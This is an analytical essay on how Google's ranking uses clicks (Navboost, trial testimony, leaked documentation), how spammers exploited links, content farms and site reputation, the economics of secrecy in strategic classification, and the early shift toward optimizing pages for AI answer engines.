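Q*, siteAuthority and unauthoritativeScore all seem to estimate something like what raters look for. It would therefore also be a mistake to conclude that Google computes nothing of the kind, as Rand Fishkin came close to doing when the leak barely mentioned expertise. And because Google trains some models on ratings, a biography could help a page if raters tended to prefer pages with one and a model picked up the pattern, even if nobody at Google had decided that biographies should count. Outsiders couldn't tell from the guidelines or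 the leak whether this had happened.

### Does knowing the target help predict changes?

A fair comparison would need two groups of SEOs to publish dated predictions, one working from the guidelines and the other from supposed signals. No such contest is among the evidence described here. Some cases from the experiments and testimony give a rough idea of how it might go:

| Case | Guess from signals | Guess from the guidelines | Outcome |
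|---|---|---|---|
| Latin page about nose surgery | Ranks well, because the keywords are in the right places | Ranks badly, because no patient could read it | First place by Kyle Roof's account, then removal |
| Holocaust denier's page | May rank well, because it matches the query | Ranks below reliable sources | Reportedly first, until engineers changed the ranking |
| Synonym removed from titles of car listings | Loses traffic | Little change, because readers lose little | Traffic fell by 20% and 27% in two regions |
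| Date updated daily on an unchanged page | Gains traffic by looking fresh | No gain, because the page is no better | Traffic rose by 8% |

Nobody wrote these guesses down beforehand, and it is easy to guess right once the outcome is known. Both groups would also have predicted that good pages rank well, but those cases get less attention than ranking failures. Still, it is plausible that signals were the better guide to what would happen in the next few weeks, and the guidelines to what Google would want to fix once it noticed.

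That makes the guidelines more useful to someone building a site over ten years than to someone who needs visitors within a few months. They don't show when or how Google will fix a problem, and a fix may take years if engineers can't find a signal that separates good pages from bad ones. Knowing the target can also help an SEO decide which patents to take seriously, by asking whether the method would be likely to raise raters' grades. This test rules out some bad ideas but still lets many wrong ones through. The reasonable surfer passes easily, but registration length also passes if it helps to identify spam.

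Predictions from the guidelines are also hard to prove wrong. If a site with careful, well-sourced articles loses half its traffic, its owner can't tell whether raters would have graded the articles lower than expected, competitors improved, or a ranking signal scored the site inaccurately. An SEO who promised that good pages would rank well can always say the pages weren't good enough.

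## The dispute over whether Google ranks by clicks

For more than 15 years SEOs disagreed about whether Google ranks pages by what users click. They polled one another, read patents and ran live experiments, while Google's representatives discouraged the idea. In 2023 two senior search engineers, one of whom had left Google, settled the main point under oath.

The idea was always plausible because clicks help with the hardest part of search, judging whether a page is relevant to a query. A person can judge this by reading the page, but for most of Google's history computers read very poorly. Eric Lehman, who worked on Google's ranking for over 17 years, testified that Google works around this by showing people results and recording how they react (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Public Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 7*, 2023). If many people who search for "cat" click on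 pages that mention only kittens, Google can learn that the words are related. In one presentation, Lehman compared about a million human ratings with about 100 billion clicks.

Clicks are also easy to misread. In a short click, the user opens a result and soon returns to Google. In a long click, the user stays away for perhaps two minutes. Lehman said that long clicks are usually better, but that the length of a click is only weakly related to relevance. Someone who needs a phone number may find it in five seconds and leave satisfied, while someone watching a video may sit through several minutes of appeals to subscribe.

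### Early evidence

Google's patents gave SEOs an early reason to suspect that clicks mattered. Several cover "implicit user feedback" (what people do with search results rather than what they say about them). Hyung-Jin Kim, who later described Google's signals for the antitrust case, was an inventor on some of them. Mike King of iPullRank also cites a 2007 patent on time-based ranking that describes using click logs to change results.

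Some SEOs acted on the idea that Google ranks by clicks long before anyone confirmed it. AJ Kohn, an SEO consultant, wrote in Blind Five Year Old's *What Pandu Nayak Taught Me About SEO* (2023) that he had assumed for more than a decade that Google rewards long clicks. He therefore advised a local directory to show a doctor's ratings from other sites, so that visitors wouldn't go back to Google to look for them.

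Other specialists were less sure, and the panel polled in 2007 gave user behavior only a middling score. But Kevin Lacker, an engineer who worked on Google's search quality from 2005 to 2009, partly on the Navboost team, wrote in a forum post long afterward that by 2007 click data was "arguably the single most important component of the algorithm", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Ex-Googler Forum Statements On Google Navboost* (2024). People tend to think highly of their own team's work, but if Lacker is even roughly right, the panel badly underrated clicks.

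Correlation studies and fitted models couldn't correct the panel because they had no click data. But an SEO could create some clicks and watch what happened to the rankings.

### Fishkin asks for clicks

At 6:03 p.m. Pacific time on April 30, 2014, Rand Fishkin searched Google for "imec lab". A blog post he had published the week before ranked seventh in the US results, as it had just after publication. He then asked people on Twitter to run the same search and click on the post. By 9:01 p.m., the post ranked first.

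Fishkin reported in SparkToro's *Queries & Clicks May Influence Google’s Results More Directly Than Previously Suspected* that the post received 228 visits from Google that day, up from 7 the day before. He estimated that 175 to 250 people had responded to the tweet.

The tweet might also have led people to link to the post, which could have raised its ranking even if clicks had no effect. The results in other countries are some evidence against this. After the test, the post ranked between sixth and ninth in Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, South Africa and Ireland. New links would probably have raised its ranking there too, whereas Fishkin thought that the vast majority of the clicks had come from the United States. But he hadn't recorded the post's rankings in those countries before the tweet, so the comparison assumes that it had ranked about seventh there as well.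 He also ran only one test, of one page on a rare query, and said it was not enough evidence to be certain.

Other tests gave mixed support. Posting as randfish on a forum run by Moz, Fishkin said an earlier experiment had suggested that the number of searches and the rate of clicks could influence rankings. But the gains didn't last. In another thread, he wrote that artificial searches and clicks, "even in our tests, only had a very short lifespan". He advised against using them to improve a page's ranking, because Google can see where searches come from and who makes them.

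Several explanations fit the page's brief rise. Google may have recognized the clicks as artificial and discarded them. Ordinary searchers may have preferred other results once the followers stopped clicking. Or the clicks may have triggered a system meant to give pages a temporary boost when interest suddenly increases. An experimenter who saw the page rise and fall couldn't tell which had happened.

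### What Google said

Google's representatives answered questions about clicks many times. Their replies became blunter and then changed direction:

| Date | Speaker | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Gary Illyes | "Using clicks directly in ranking would be a mistake" |
| February 2019 | Gary Illyes | "Dwell time, CTR, whatever Fishkin's new theory is, those are generally made up crap" |
| November 2019 | Martin Splitt | "We're not using such metrics" |
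| September 2023 | Gary Illyes | "Technically, yes" |

CTR, or clickthrough rate, is the share of people who click on a result after Google shows it to them.

In the 2015 interview, which iPullRank reproduces, Illyes said Google used clicks mainly for evaluation and experiments. He also said many people were trying to add noise to the click data, and named Fishkin as someone experimenting with it.

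Using clicks to evaluate ranking methods is different from using them to rank pages directly. Suppose engineers test a change that favors recipes with photographs. If users seem to prefer the new results, the engineers may launch the change, and every recipe with photographs benefits. Clicks on one baker's recipe have helped the engineers choose a ranking method, but they haven't raised that recipe in particular, as they would if Google used clicks directly. Fishkin's test was small, but it was interesting because evaluation can't easily explain why a single blog post rose six places in three hours.

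Illyes's 2015 reply that using clicks directly "would be a mistake" is an opinion about whether Google should do so, though it sounds like a denial that Google does. In the same answer, Illyes said that Google would look at which result a user had clicked when personalizing results, for example to learn whether someone who searched for "apple" meant the company or the fruit.

When asked in 2019 whether RankBrain considers how users behave, Illyes admitted that it uses past search data to predict what a user would most likely click on for a new query, according to Marie Haynes' *February 8 2019 Gary Illyes Reddit AMA* (2019). He said this data described what happened on the results page, not on the page the user visited, and then dismissed Fishkin's theories. Trade coverage focused on the dismissal. Search Engine Land's *How Google will shift resources to media search and other tidbits* reported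 that Google had once again said it didn't use such signals.

In 2023 an interviewer asked Illyes whether Google uses click data in ranking. Illyes said "Technically, yes", because historical search data is part of RankBrain, according to Search Engine Land's *AMA with Google’s Gary Illyes*. He had said essentially the same thing about RankBrain four years earlier, but without framing it as a yes.

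Kohn thought Google's replies had almost always been "technically right". Google can deny that clickthrough rate affects rankings if it uses clicks only as part of a larger model of user behavior. It can defend a denial about dwell time in a similar way, by distinguishing the results page from the visited page. But Google can record when a user clicks a result and when they come back, and the time between the two is a fair estimate of how long they stayed. The court's 2025 opinion, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, lists whether and how quickly a user clicks back among the data Google collects.

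Splitt's reply is the hardest to defend in this way. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Another Google Says We Don't Use User Behavior As A Ranking Factor* (2019), he was asked whether Google uses signals "such as dwelling time/time on page" and, if so, where it gets the data. He may have been thinking of Google Analytics, which the question mentioned, or may not have known about Navboost. But Lacker described Google boosting results for long clicks before 2010, and the leaked documentation from 2024 includes long clicks. Google would have to have stopped using them and started again for the reply to be accurate in its ordinary sense.

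### A big table of clicks

Lehman told the court that Navboost was "just a big table", not a machine-learning system, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* (2025). For each query, the table records how many clicks each page received and a little extra data. Google can look up the pages for a query or the queries for a page, according to the Justice Department's notes of Pandu Nayak's call.

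Nayak, who had supervised Lehman at Google, testified that Navboost dates from about 2005 and may be older. Its table covers the last 13 months of clicks; before 2017 it covered 18. Nayak repeatedly resisted the suggestion that Navboost alone selects the few hundred pages that Google ranks in detail, since many good pages have no clicks.

Google divides the table by place and by type of device. An example in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) comes from an internal newsletter of August 2014. People who searched for "norton pub" on a desktop computer meant a publishing company, while people on phones wanted a pub. Suppose the clicks looked like this (the numbers are invented):

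| Device | Clicks on the pub | Clicks on the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 60 | 20 |
| Desktop | 10 | 70 |
| Both | 70 | 90 |

A single table of clicks from all devices would favor the publisher for everyone, although three quarters of the clicks on phones went to results about the pub. A separate table for each device would fix this, but it would not account for where people are. Two of the three most-clicked results on phones were about a pub in Rochester, New York, and were of little use to people elsewhere.

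The newsletter, published less than four months after Fishkin's test, confirms that Google was already keeping separate click data for different groups of users. Fishkin had guessed that the post rose only in the United States because the clicks came from there. His guess was a good one, though nobody has shown that Navboost in particular raised the post's ranking.

Navboost also makes smaller adjustments when it has few clicks. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings* (2023), Lehman described a query for which one person had clicked one result and two had clicked another. If those two were in the United States and the current user is in Australia, their clicks may not be very useful.

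Lehman did not give the real formula, but one simple way to get this effect is to divide a page's long clicks by its total clicks plus 50. A page with two long clicks out of two then scores 2/52, or 0.04, while one with 800 out of 1,000 scores 800/1,050, or 0.76. Any formula of this kind stops a couple of users from moving a page very far in the rankings.

Another difficulty is that users tend to click on the first result partly because it comes first. Nayak recalled an early signal that compared how often Google showed a link with how often people clicked on it. This signal would have reinforced Google's existing order, so an engineer developed a version that corrected for position.

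Suppose 30% of users click on a typical first result and 15% on a typical second one. For the query "currency conversion", the first result gets its usual 30% and the second gets 20%. The second result's rate is a third higher than is typical for its position, so it may be the better page. An SEO who compared only the clickthrough rates would conclude that the first was better. The public notes redact the signal's name, so it isn't clear whether this correction for position is part of Navboost.

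### Good clicks, bad clicks and squashing

The documentation leaked in 2024 added some detail about how Google sorts clicks. One module has attributes called goodClicks, badClicks and lastLongestClicks. Google doesn't describe them, so an outsider can't tell exactly what makes a click good or bad. King took lastLongestClicks to record which result had the longest click in a search session, which fits the testimony about long clicks. Google describes another attribute, unicornClicks, as the clicks "associated with an event from a Unicorn user" but doesn't explain who these users are.

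Google describes the module as holding click and impression signals for "Craps", where an impression is one showing of a result. King treated Craps as part of Navboost. This is plausible, because Google also divides this click data by country and device, but the module's description doesn't mention Navboost, although the name "Navboost" appears 84 times elsewhere in the documentation.

The module also distinguishes "squashed" from "unsquashed" clicks. King found a definition in a Google patent on local search, where squashing is a function that "prevents one large signal from dominating the others". The leaked documentation doesn't give the function that Google applies to clicks, but a logarithm is a common choice. Suppose a search engine adds a page's quality score to a score for its clicks, and the owner of a poor page has bought thousands of clicks:

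| Page | Quality | Clicks | Quality + clicks/100 | Quality + log₁₀(clicks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor page with bought clicks | 1 | 10,000 | 101 | 5 |
| Good page | 4 | 100 | 5 | 6 |

The poor page wins easily without squashing, because the bought clicks outweigh everything else. Squashing makes it lose, and its owner would have to buy another 90,000 clicks to tie.

Squashing doesn't identify fake clicks, so the poor page still has the higher click score, and a patient buyer of clicks could still gain something. King interpreted squashing as protection against manipulation, which it can be. But it would be useful to a search engine even if nobody cheated, because a famous page can collect a huge number of genuine clicks without being the best answer.

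### What outsiders got right

The claim that Google uses clicks directly in ranking counts as confirmed, as far as which inputs Google uses. It is one of SEOs' best results because Google had never clearly announced that it used clicks, although it had announced that it used links. Fishkin was also right to suspect that clicks might affect the ranking of a particular page for a particular query, as well as helping engineers choose between versions of the algorithm.

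Confirmation that Google uses clicks doesn't make every test that supported the idea a good one. Lehman said Google has a "fast response system" for using clicks on a new topic as quickly as possible. This system might explain a rise within three hours better than a table covering more than a year, and might also explain why the effect was so brief. If so, Fishkin was right about clicks, but he was observing the fast response system rather than the effect of the table.

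Outsiders could perhaps have discovered the division by country by asking followers in one country at a time to click. The form of the squashing function would have been much harder to find. To plot it, an experimenter would need to send different numbers of clicks to similar pages and measure how much each page's ranking changed. But if Google discards clicks it considers artificial, the results would reflect both the filter and the function. Genuine clicks would avoid the filter, but an experimenter can't control how many each page receives.

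How much weight Google gives to clicks is still unknown, and neither Lehman nor Nayak gave a number. Lehman wrote in a 2020 presentation that "learning from logs is the main mechanism behind ranking" (logs are Google's records of searches and clicks). He told the court that he had been trying to cheer up the team that maintained the logs, who were stuck at home during the pandemic. Nayak called Navboost important but "by no means the only factor". He was a Google executive testifying in the company's defense, so he had a reason to play down user data.

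The weight Google gave to clicks had probably also changed by the time of the trial. Lehman had once thought that computers would need to watch people's reactions to learn language. He was shocked around 2018 when BERT beat all of Google's earlier systems combined at finding short answers to questions, and surprised when large models learned from text alone. An important later system used no user data. SEOs may therefore have got confirmation that Google used clicks just as clicks were becoming less important, although Navboost was still in use in 2025.

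SEOs who correctly inferred that Google uses clicks as an input could still wrongly conclude that clicks are its goal. According to the Justice Department's notes, Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for a better experience. A site owner who wrote misleading titles to attract clicks would therefore be working against Google's goal, even though clicks are one of its inputs.

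Kohn's record was mixed. He was right about long clicks. He also reported that a client's rankings rose soon after a new meta description made more people click on its results. Without a control group, this only suggests that descriptions can affect rankings through clicks. But Kohn also said he would be surprised if Google had a working ranking model based on Chrome data, and evidence in the antitrust case later suggested that it did.

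### How much the denials mattered

The denials were part of a deliberate policy. In a presentation for Google researchers, Lehman included a slide headed "sensitive topics", with instructions not to discuss clicks except with people who needed to know and wouldn't talk about it outside the company. The slide also read, "Google has a public position. It is debatable. But please don't craft your own."

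Under questioning, Lehman said that Google tried not to give SEOs "a really clear and unambiguous message that we use user data". Google would say that it used clicks for evaluation and that using them in ranking was difficult, without "outright saying we don't do it". Illyes's 2015 reply follows this approach closely. The 2019 replies seem to go further than the position Lehman described, and the phrase "made up crap" also disparaged a named person for a theory that was largely correct.

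These replies probably didn't persuade most SEOs. Search Engine Roundtable told readers it knew most of them didn't believe the 2019 remark when it reported it. Lehman testified that "pretty much everybody knows Google uses clicks in ranking". Some people inside Google had asked why the company was still trying to hide it.

But the replies probably did prolong the argument. Search Engine Roundtable described Illyes as a straight shooter who wouldn't say such a thing unless he believed it. King blamed the confusion, which continued even after the trial, on Google's representatives and the trade publications that repeated their claims. More than nine years passed between Fishkin's test and Lehman's testimony. Nobody can say how much sooner SEOs would have agreed if Google had declined to comment, since Fishkin's short-lived results would still have left room for doubt.

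Google's defense is that a clear admission would have encouraged people to fake clicks, which could damage the results for everyone. This argument is serious because even if most SEOs suspected the truth, some would hesitate to pay for clicks that might do nothing. Confirmation from Google would have removed that doubt, and sellers of fake clicks could have quoted it in their advertising.

Lehman's own remark that "we're already being attacked" weakens the defense. The people most willing to fake clicks were the least likely to believe Google when it said clicks didn't matter, so the denials did more to mislead honest site owners. Yandex, by contrast, had announced that it used clicks. A search engine could evidently admit to using clicks and keep using them, though not necessarily without difficulty, since Yandex had to penalize sites that faked them.

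## How manipulators profited from partial knowledge

Someone who buys fake clicks needs to know only that clicks help and whether the page moves up, not the shape of the squashing function. More generally, a manipulator needs a signal that costs less to fake than a higher position is worth, and a way to check whether the position has improved. An SEO who wants to describe the ranking correctly needs to know far more.

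A hypothetical search engine shows how little a spammer needs to know to profit. It scores each page as a × links + b × quality, where a and b add up to 1. The leading page has 6 points for links and 8 for quality, while the spammer's page has 2 points for each. The spammer knows only that a is positive. Each extra link point costs $100, and first place is worth $2,000.

| Weight on links (a) | Link points needed to catch up | Cost | Profit |
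|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.5 | $550 | $1,450 |
| 0.5 | 10 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.2 | 28 | $2,800 | −$800 |

The spammer buys links a few at a time, checks the page's position after each purchase, and gives up after spending $1,200. This strategy makes money in the first two cases and loses $1,200 in the third. If the three weights are equally likely, the average profit is about $417. A spammer who reaches first place still doesn't know a, because the number of links needed also depends on the leading page's quality, which the spammer can't see.

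Without feedback, the spammer would have to spend the full $1,200 every time, and the average profit would fall to $133. If Google uses the method in its patent on temporary positions, that would reduce profits in this way. But if each signal pushes in only one direction, as Pandu Nayak said, a spammer who knows the direction can rely on it.

The example leaves out detection. A spammer who doesn't know how a search engine detects bought links can't predict how long a page will keep its position, so partial knowledge may be enough to reach the top but not to stay there. The page can still be profitable if it earns more than it cost before the search engine detects the links.

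### Toolbar PageRank and the market in links

In 2000 Google released a toolbar for Internet Explorer that could show the PageRank of any page a user visited as a score from 0 to 10. The journalist Danny Sullivan recalls in Search Engine Land's *RIP Google PageRank score* that most users probably never turned this feature on, but search engine optimizers did.

A high score didn't guarantee a high ranking, but it gave SEOs a number to raise. It also helped people price links, since a buyer could look up the score of the page that would carry the link. Networks sprang up to sell links. Google penalized one of them, SearchKing, and removed some of its members from the results or cut their scores. SearchKing sued and lost because the judge ruled that search results were opinions protected by the First Amendment. New networks replaced the ones Google closed down.

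People who didn't want to pay for links left their own in blog comments and forums. In 2005 Google backed nofollow, a tag that stops a link from passing PageRank. Sullivan thought the tag did little to stop link spam but made people blame Google less for it.

Google withdrew the score gradually. It removed PageRank from its tool for site owners in 2009 and apparently last updated the toolbar's scores in 2013. *Google Toolbar PageRank officially goes dark* (Schwartz, 2016) reported that the toolbar's feed stopped on April 15, 2016. The score had been public for about 16 years, although it was out of date for the last few.

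Sullivan blamed Google for the link market because it had made the score visible. The toolbar probably helped the market grow, but Google's founders had already revealed in 1998 that links counted. People might well have bought links without the toolbar, with a worse idea of what they were worth. Sullivan expected sales to continue after 2016, since buyers would still know that Google relied on links and could still watch their rankings.

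The best-known buyer of links was J.C. Penney. In February 2011 the New York Times reported that the retailer had spent months at or near the top of Google's results for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs", including during the holiday shopping season. The newspaper's expert found links to Penney's site on about 2,000 pages, many of them on sites unrelated to clothes or furniture. Penney said it hadn't authorized the links and fired its SEO firm. Google demoted the site after the Times contacted Google about it, and Penney's average position for 59 searches fell from 1.3 on February 1 to 52 on February 10.

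Whoever placed those links only needed to know that links help a page rank, especially when their text matches the search. This had been public knowledge for more than a decade. The scheme lasted through the most valuable weeks of the retailer's year, and Google demoted the site only after a newspaper asked about it.

### Content farms

Content farms faked a different signal, the words on the page, by publishing huge numbers of cheap articles, each aimed at something people searched for. According to the Justice Department's notes, Hyung-Jin Kim's page quality team at Google dates from around 2008, when content farms were becoming a problem.

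Publishing on this scale can make up for not knowing which articles will rank well. At the 50 cents an article that Kim recalled, 20 articles cost $10. If each visit earns half a cent from advertising (an invented figure), the farm profits as long as one article gets more than 2,000 visits, even if the other 19 get none.

Google's main response was Panda, an update that lowered the ranking of sites with a lot of poor content. *The enshittification of online search* (2025), a study of search results for coding advice, dates it to 2011. Google said at the time that Panda noticeably changed the results of nearly 12% of US searches. Penguin, which targeted link schemes and other spam, followed in April 2012 and noticeably affected about 3% of searches in English, by Google's estimate. Content farms had therefore been a problem for roughly three years before a major update targeted them. For paid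 links, about twelve years passed between the toolbar's release and Penguin, though Google penalized individual networks in the meantime.

Those percentages measure how many searches changed. They don't show how much spam Google removed, how many farms went out of business, or how much money their owners had already made.

### Borrowing another site's reputation

Some manipulators publish pages on sites that search engines already trust, a practice SEOs call parasite SEO. In an example from ITIF's *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), a respected medical site hosts a page promoting online casinos, and the page ranks well because of the site's standing. Fortune (2024) wrote about "SEO parasites" in January 2024, before Google had a specific policy against them.

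The method exploits the site-wide signals that SEOs and Google's representatives argued about for years. A casino's marketers could put a page on a trusted site and see whether it ranked better than the same page on their own site. They didn't need to know whether Google had a score called siteAuthority.

Google introduced a policy against "site reputation abuse" in March 2024 and widened it that November. The policy let Google demote sites by hand, which upset news publishers that earned money from sponsored pages. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating the policy under the Digital Markets Act, which governs how the largest technology companies treat other businesses. Search Engine Land's *EU investigating Google over site reputation abuse policy* notes that fines under the law can reach 10% of a company's global revenue.

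Google announced on August 28, 2026, in *Update to the Site Reputation Policy*, that it would change how it enforces the policy in the European Economic Area. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* reports that the manual demotions ended there on August 30 but continue elsewhere, so the same page can now rank differently depending on where the searcher is. Instead of imposing penalties, Google can rank the affected section of a site separately from the rest, according to Montti's *Google Updates Site Reputation Abuse Policy* (2026).

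Ranking sections separately could be the better defense if it works, although ITIF, a think tank, presents the change as a drawback of the European law. The casino page would lose the advantage it got from its host site, while the medical articles would keep theirs. The defense would also keep working once marketers knew about it, because they would gain nothing from choosing a trusted host. It is too early to tell how reliably Google can identify the sections it should rank separately.

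### Product reviews in 2022 and 2023

The fullest measurement of how much spam got through is in *Is Google Getting Worse*, by Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024). They searched for the "best" product in 7,392 categories and collected the top 20 results for each. They first ran the searches in August 2022, then repeated them about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They got Google's results through Startpage, which passes searches on to Google.

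They looked mainly at affiliate links, which pay a page's owner a commission when readers follow them and buy something. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks a fixed collection of popular pages with BM25, the standard text-matching formula.

| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links | Pages classed as reviews | Spam sites among the most common sites |
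|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29% | 54% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 3% |
| ChatNoir's whole collection | 2.35% | 7% | Not measured |

Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that commercial search engines have significant problems with highly optimized affiliate pages. But Google returned more pages with affiliate links than ChatNoir, the baseline, partly because it found more reviews, which is what the searches were for. For every 100 reviews, Google returned about 54 pages with affiliate links, ChatNoir about 46, and Bing about 71. This comparison is rough, since some pages with affiliate links weren't reviews, but it makes Google look much closer to the baseline, while Bing still looks worse.

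An affiliate link isn't proof of spam either, because careful reviewers use them too. The last column is better evidence, although it depends on two people's judgment of each site. They often struggled to tell spam from "review farms", which published poor reviews in bulk alongside some superficial articles. When they disagreed, they gave the site the benefit of the doubt. Review farms made up another 16% of the common sites in Google's results, so Panda had not ended low-quality content.

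Many spam sites began as apparently legitimate review sites, then suddenly switched to publishing masses of product listings copied from Amazon. Spam sites tended to disappear soon after a Google update, and most were defunct by the end of the study. A few, such as findthisbest.com, stayed in the results through several rounds of searches, though they often vanished after an update, at least for a while. Pages with affiliate links slowly regained ground between updates.

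This pattern suggests that spammers could get into the results without knowing how to stay there. Bevendorff and colleagues couldn't tell whether the spam sites got in through features of their pages or through links from other sites. They also had no data on what the sites cost or earned, so the evidence that spam was profitable is indirect. People kept making new sites, which they probably wouldn't have done if the old ones had generally lost money.

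Google's search spokesperson pointed out that the study found some improvement in Google's results, Search Engine Roundtable reported. That is correct for affiliate spam. But the pages' vocabulary became more repetitive on all the search engines over the year, which the researchers took as a sign that overall quality may not have improved.

These figures predate the site reputation policy and are weak evidence about product searches in 2026. Later evidence covers other kinds of search. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) compared Google's results from October 2023 and March 2024. Only about 36% of the addresses returned for a typical query in October still appeared in March, yet three core updates and two spam updates seemed to have no large effect on the average quality of the sites. This suggests that a search engine can replace most of its results without making them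 much better on average, although the average could hide bigger changes for some kinds of query.

### The case for secrecy

In January 2026 Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, gave the court an affidavit supporting Google's request to delay sharing data with competitors. "Fighting spam depends on obscurity," she wrote, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026). Her main concern was the spam score that Google must share for each page in its index. If a competitor's copy leaked, spammers could find sites that Google considered low-risk, buy or hack them, and fill them with spam.

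Bevendorff and colleagues found that several spam sites, including socialmoms.com, had quite likely been sold or hijacked, which is some evidence that the threat is real. The spammers presumably chose these sites without seeing Google's scores, so a leak would make an existing method easier.

Public Knowledge (2026), a nonprofit that opposed the delay, argued that the court's judgment already included robust safeguards and that courts routinely order monopolists to share proprietary information. This argument addresses how likely a leak is but not how much damage one would do.

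Reid also claimed more broadly that outside knowledge of a spam-fighting signal "eliminates the value" of it. PageRank is a good reason to doubt that this is true in general. Google's founders published the formula in 1998, people have bought links for most of the time since, and Google still used a form of PageRank in 2025. It evidently kept some value, though publicity must have made it less reliable.

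The toolbar's history better supports Reid's narrower point, because the toolbar, like the spam score, gave a value for each page. But spammers could check the toolbar again after every change, at least while Google kept it up to date. Google has to hand over the spam scores only once. A leaked copy would help a spammer choose a site to hack in the following months, but it wouldn't show whether the site's score changed after the hack.

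The link schemes, content farms and casino pages all flourished while Google kept its weights secret, so secrecy was not enough to prevent spam. It may still have reduced spam, but nobody can observe how much Google would have faced if it had published everything.

### The price of opacity

Computer scientists have studied a simplified version of this dispute under the name strategic classification. A decision-maker sets a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and those people change what they can about themselves to pass. Banks have this problem when applicants open extra credit cards to look more creditworthy.

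In the basic model, everyone knows the rule, and the decision-maker allows for the changes people will make. For example, suppose a search engine is meant to accept every page with a natural score of at least 0. Passing is worth 2 to a page's owner, and raising the score by one point costs 1, so no owner will pay for more than two points. The engine therefore sets the bar at 2. Owners of pages at 0 or above can reach it for 2 or less, and owners of pages below 0 can't. The published rule sorts the pages correctly, but many honest owners have to spend money to pass.

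In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when the decision-maker keeps such a rule secret and people have to guess it from examples. They defined the price of opacity as the error rate under secrecy minus the error rate under openness, so a positive value means that secrecy makes the decisions worse.

In the example, suppose the natural scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and all the owners make the same guess about the bar:

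| Owners' guess | Deserving pages that fail | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | None | 0 |
| 1.8 | All those with natural scores from 0 to 2 | 47.7 points |
| 2.3 | Those with natural scores from 0 to 0.3 | 11.8 points |

A small error in the guess can cause a large error in the results because so many pages end up close to the bar. If the guess is slightly too low, owners pay to reach 1.8 and fall just short of the real bar. If it is slightly too high, some deserving owners decide passing would cost too much and don't try.

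Ghalme and colleagues found the same effect with data on 20,222 loans from Prosper, an online lending platform. They simulated applicants who could alter features such as their available credit and who learned the secret rule from other people's results. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few examples, and by about 4 points even when they saw 4,096.

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits them with being the first to show that secrecy can make decisions worse in this setting, though they also found cases in which it improved them. Their result concerns a decision-maker who designs a rule expecting people to know it, then hides it. A search engine that had never allowed for manipulation might do much worse by publishing its formula.

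Ranking also differs from lending in that a bank can approve everyone who qualifies, but only one page can come first. If every owner buys the same number of link points, the order stays the same and they have all wasted their money.

### When each side is right

Publishing the bar works in the example partly because all owners pay the same price per point. Spammers with their own link networks may pay less. If they pay half as much, they can afford four points, and a bar of 2 lets in spam pages with natural scores as low as −2. Raising the bar to 4 keeps out spam pages with natural scores below 0, but it also rejects honest pages between 0 and 2. No published bar separates the two groups, so the search engine has to find a signal that is harder to fake, or keep the bar secret and hope that spammers guess it badly.

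Spammers may well guess better than honest owners, though. In the loan experiment, when applicants saw few examples, secrecy caused about half of the qualified applicants who would have passed under an open rule to be rejected. A baker with one website also sees few examples, while a spammer with hundreds of sites can try something different on each and carry on after losing most of them. Ghalme and colleagues also quote an earlier warning by Hardt and colleagues that outsiders can often learn a secret rule from its results. Secrecy then holds back newcomers and honest owners more than professional spammers.

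Reid's argument is strongest for signals that work only because nobody has thought to fake them. Suppose a popular spam generator leaves the same odd comment in the code of every page. A search engine can use the comment to find the spam, but spammers could delete it in seconds if they knew. Honest site owners don't need to know about it, so the search engine loses nothing by keeping quiet. Spammers will probably find out eventually, but until then the search engine can catch spam that it would miss if it published the rule.

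The argument is weakest for qualities that honest owners have to work toward and that take spammers about as much work to imitate. If a search engine rewards reviewers for testing products themselves, announcing this gives honest reviewers a reason to do it. A spammer who responds by testing the products is no longer much of a problem. But the search engine has to be able to tell a real test from an invented one, or it will reward whoever describes a test most convincingly.

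The spam score is a harder case. An owner whose site Google has wrongly marked as spam would need to see the score to know what to dispute, but a spammer looking for a site to hack would also want to see it.

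## Optimizing pages for AI answer engines

Site owners and spammers now also have AI answer engines to influence. These systems, such as Perplexity, ChatGPT's search feature and Google's AI Overviews, answer questions in prose and cite some of their sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) points out that with a ranked list, users chose what to read and whom to trust. An AI Overview gives them one prose answer above all the other results. Practitioners call the work of getting pages into such answers generative engine optimization (GEO).

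### What the language model adds

An answer engine still starts with a search. According to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the engine usually rewrites the question as search queries, retrieves pages, scores them again and passes the best ones to a language model, which writes the answer with citations. A page that ranks well can still fail at the last step, because the model may ignore it or cite it without using anything distinctive from it.

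The weights become the hardest of the hidden objective's four levels to infer. Google's engineers can plot most of their hand-made signals and find the thresholds. A language model reads several pages together, and the effect of adding a quotation to one page may depend on the question and on everything else the model has read. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) treat the score that decides which pages get cited as something the model has learned implicitly. Inputs also become harder to identify, since any wording might matter. Outsiders lose less information about the target metric and the company's purpose, because they could learn little about either from ranked lists.

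The answers also change from run to run. Rand Fishkin and Patrick O'Donnell, whose startup Gumshoe.ai tracks AI answers, asked AI tools for brand recommendations 2,961 times. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, the chance of getting the same list of brands twice from ChatGPT or Google's AI was below 1%, and the chance of getting the same list in the same order was below 0.1%.

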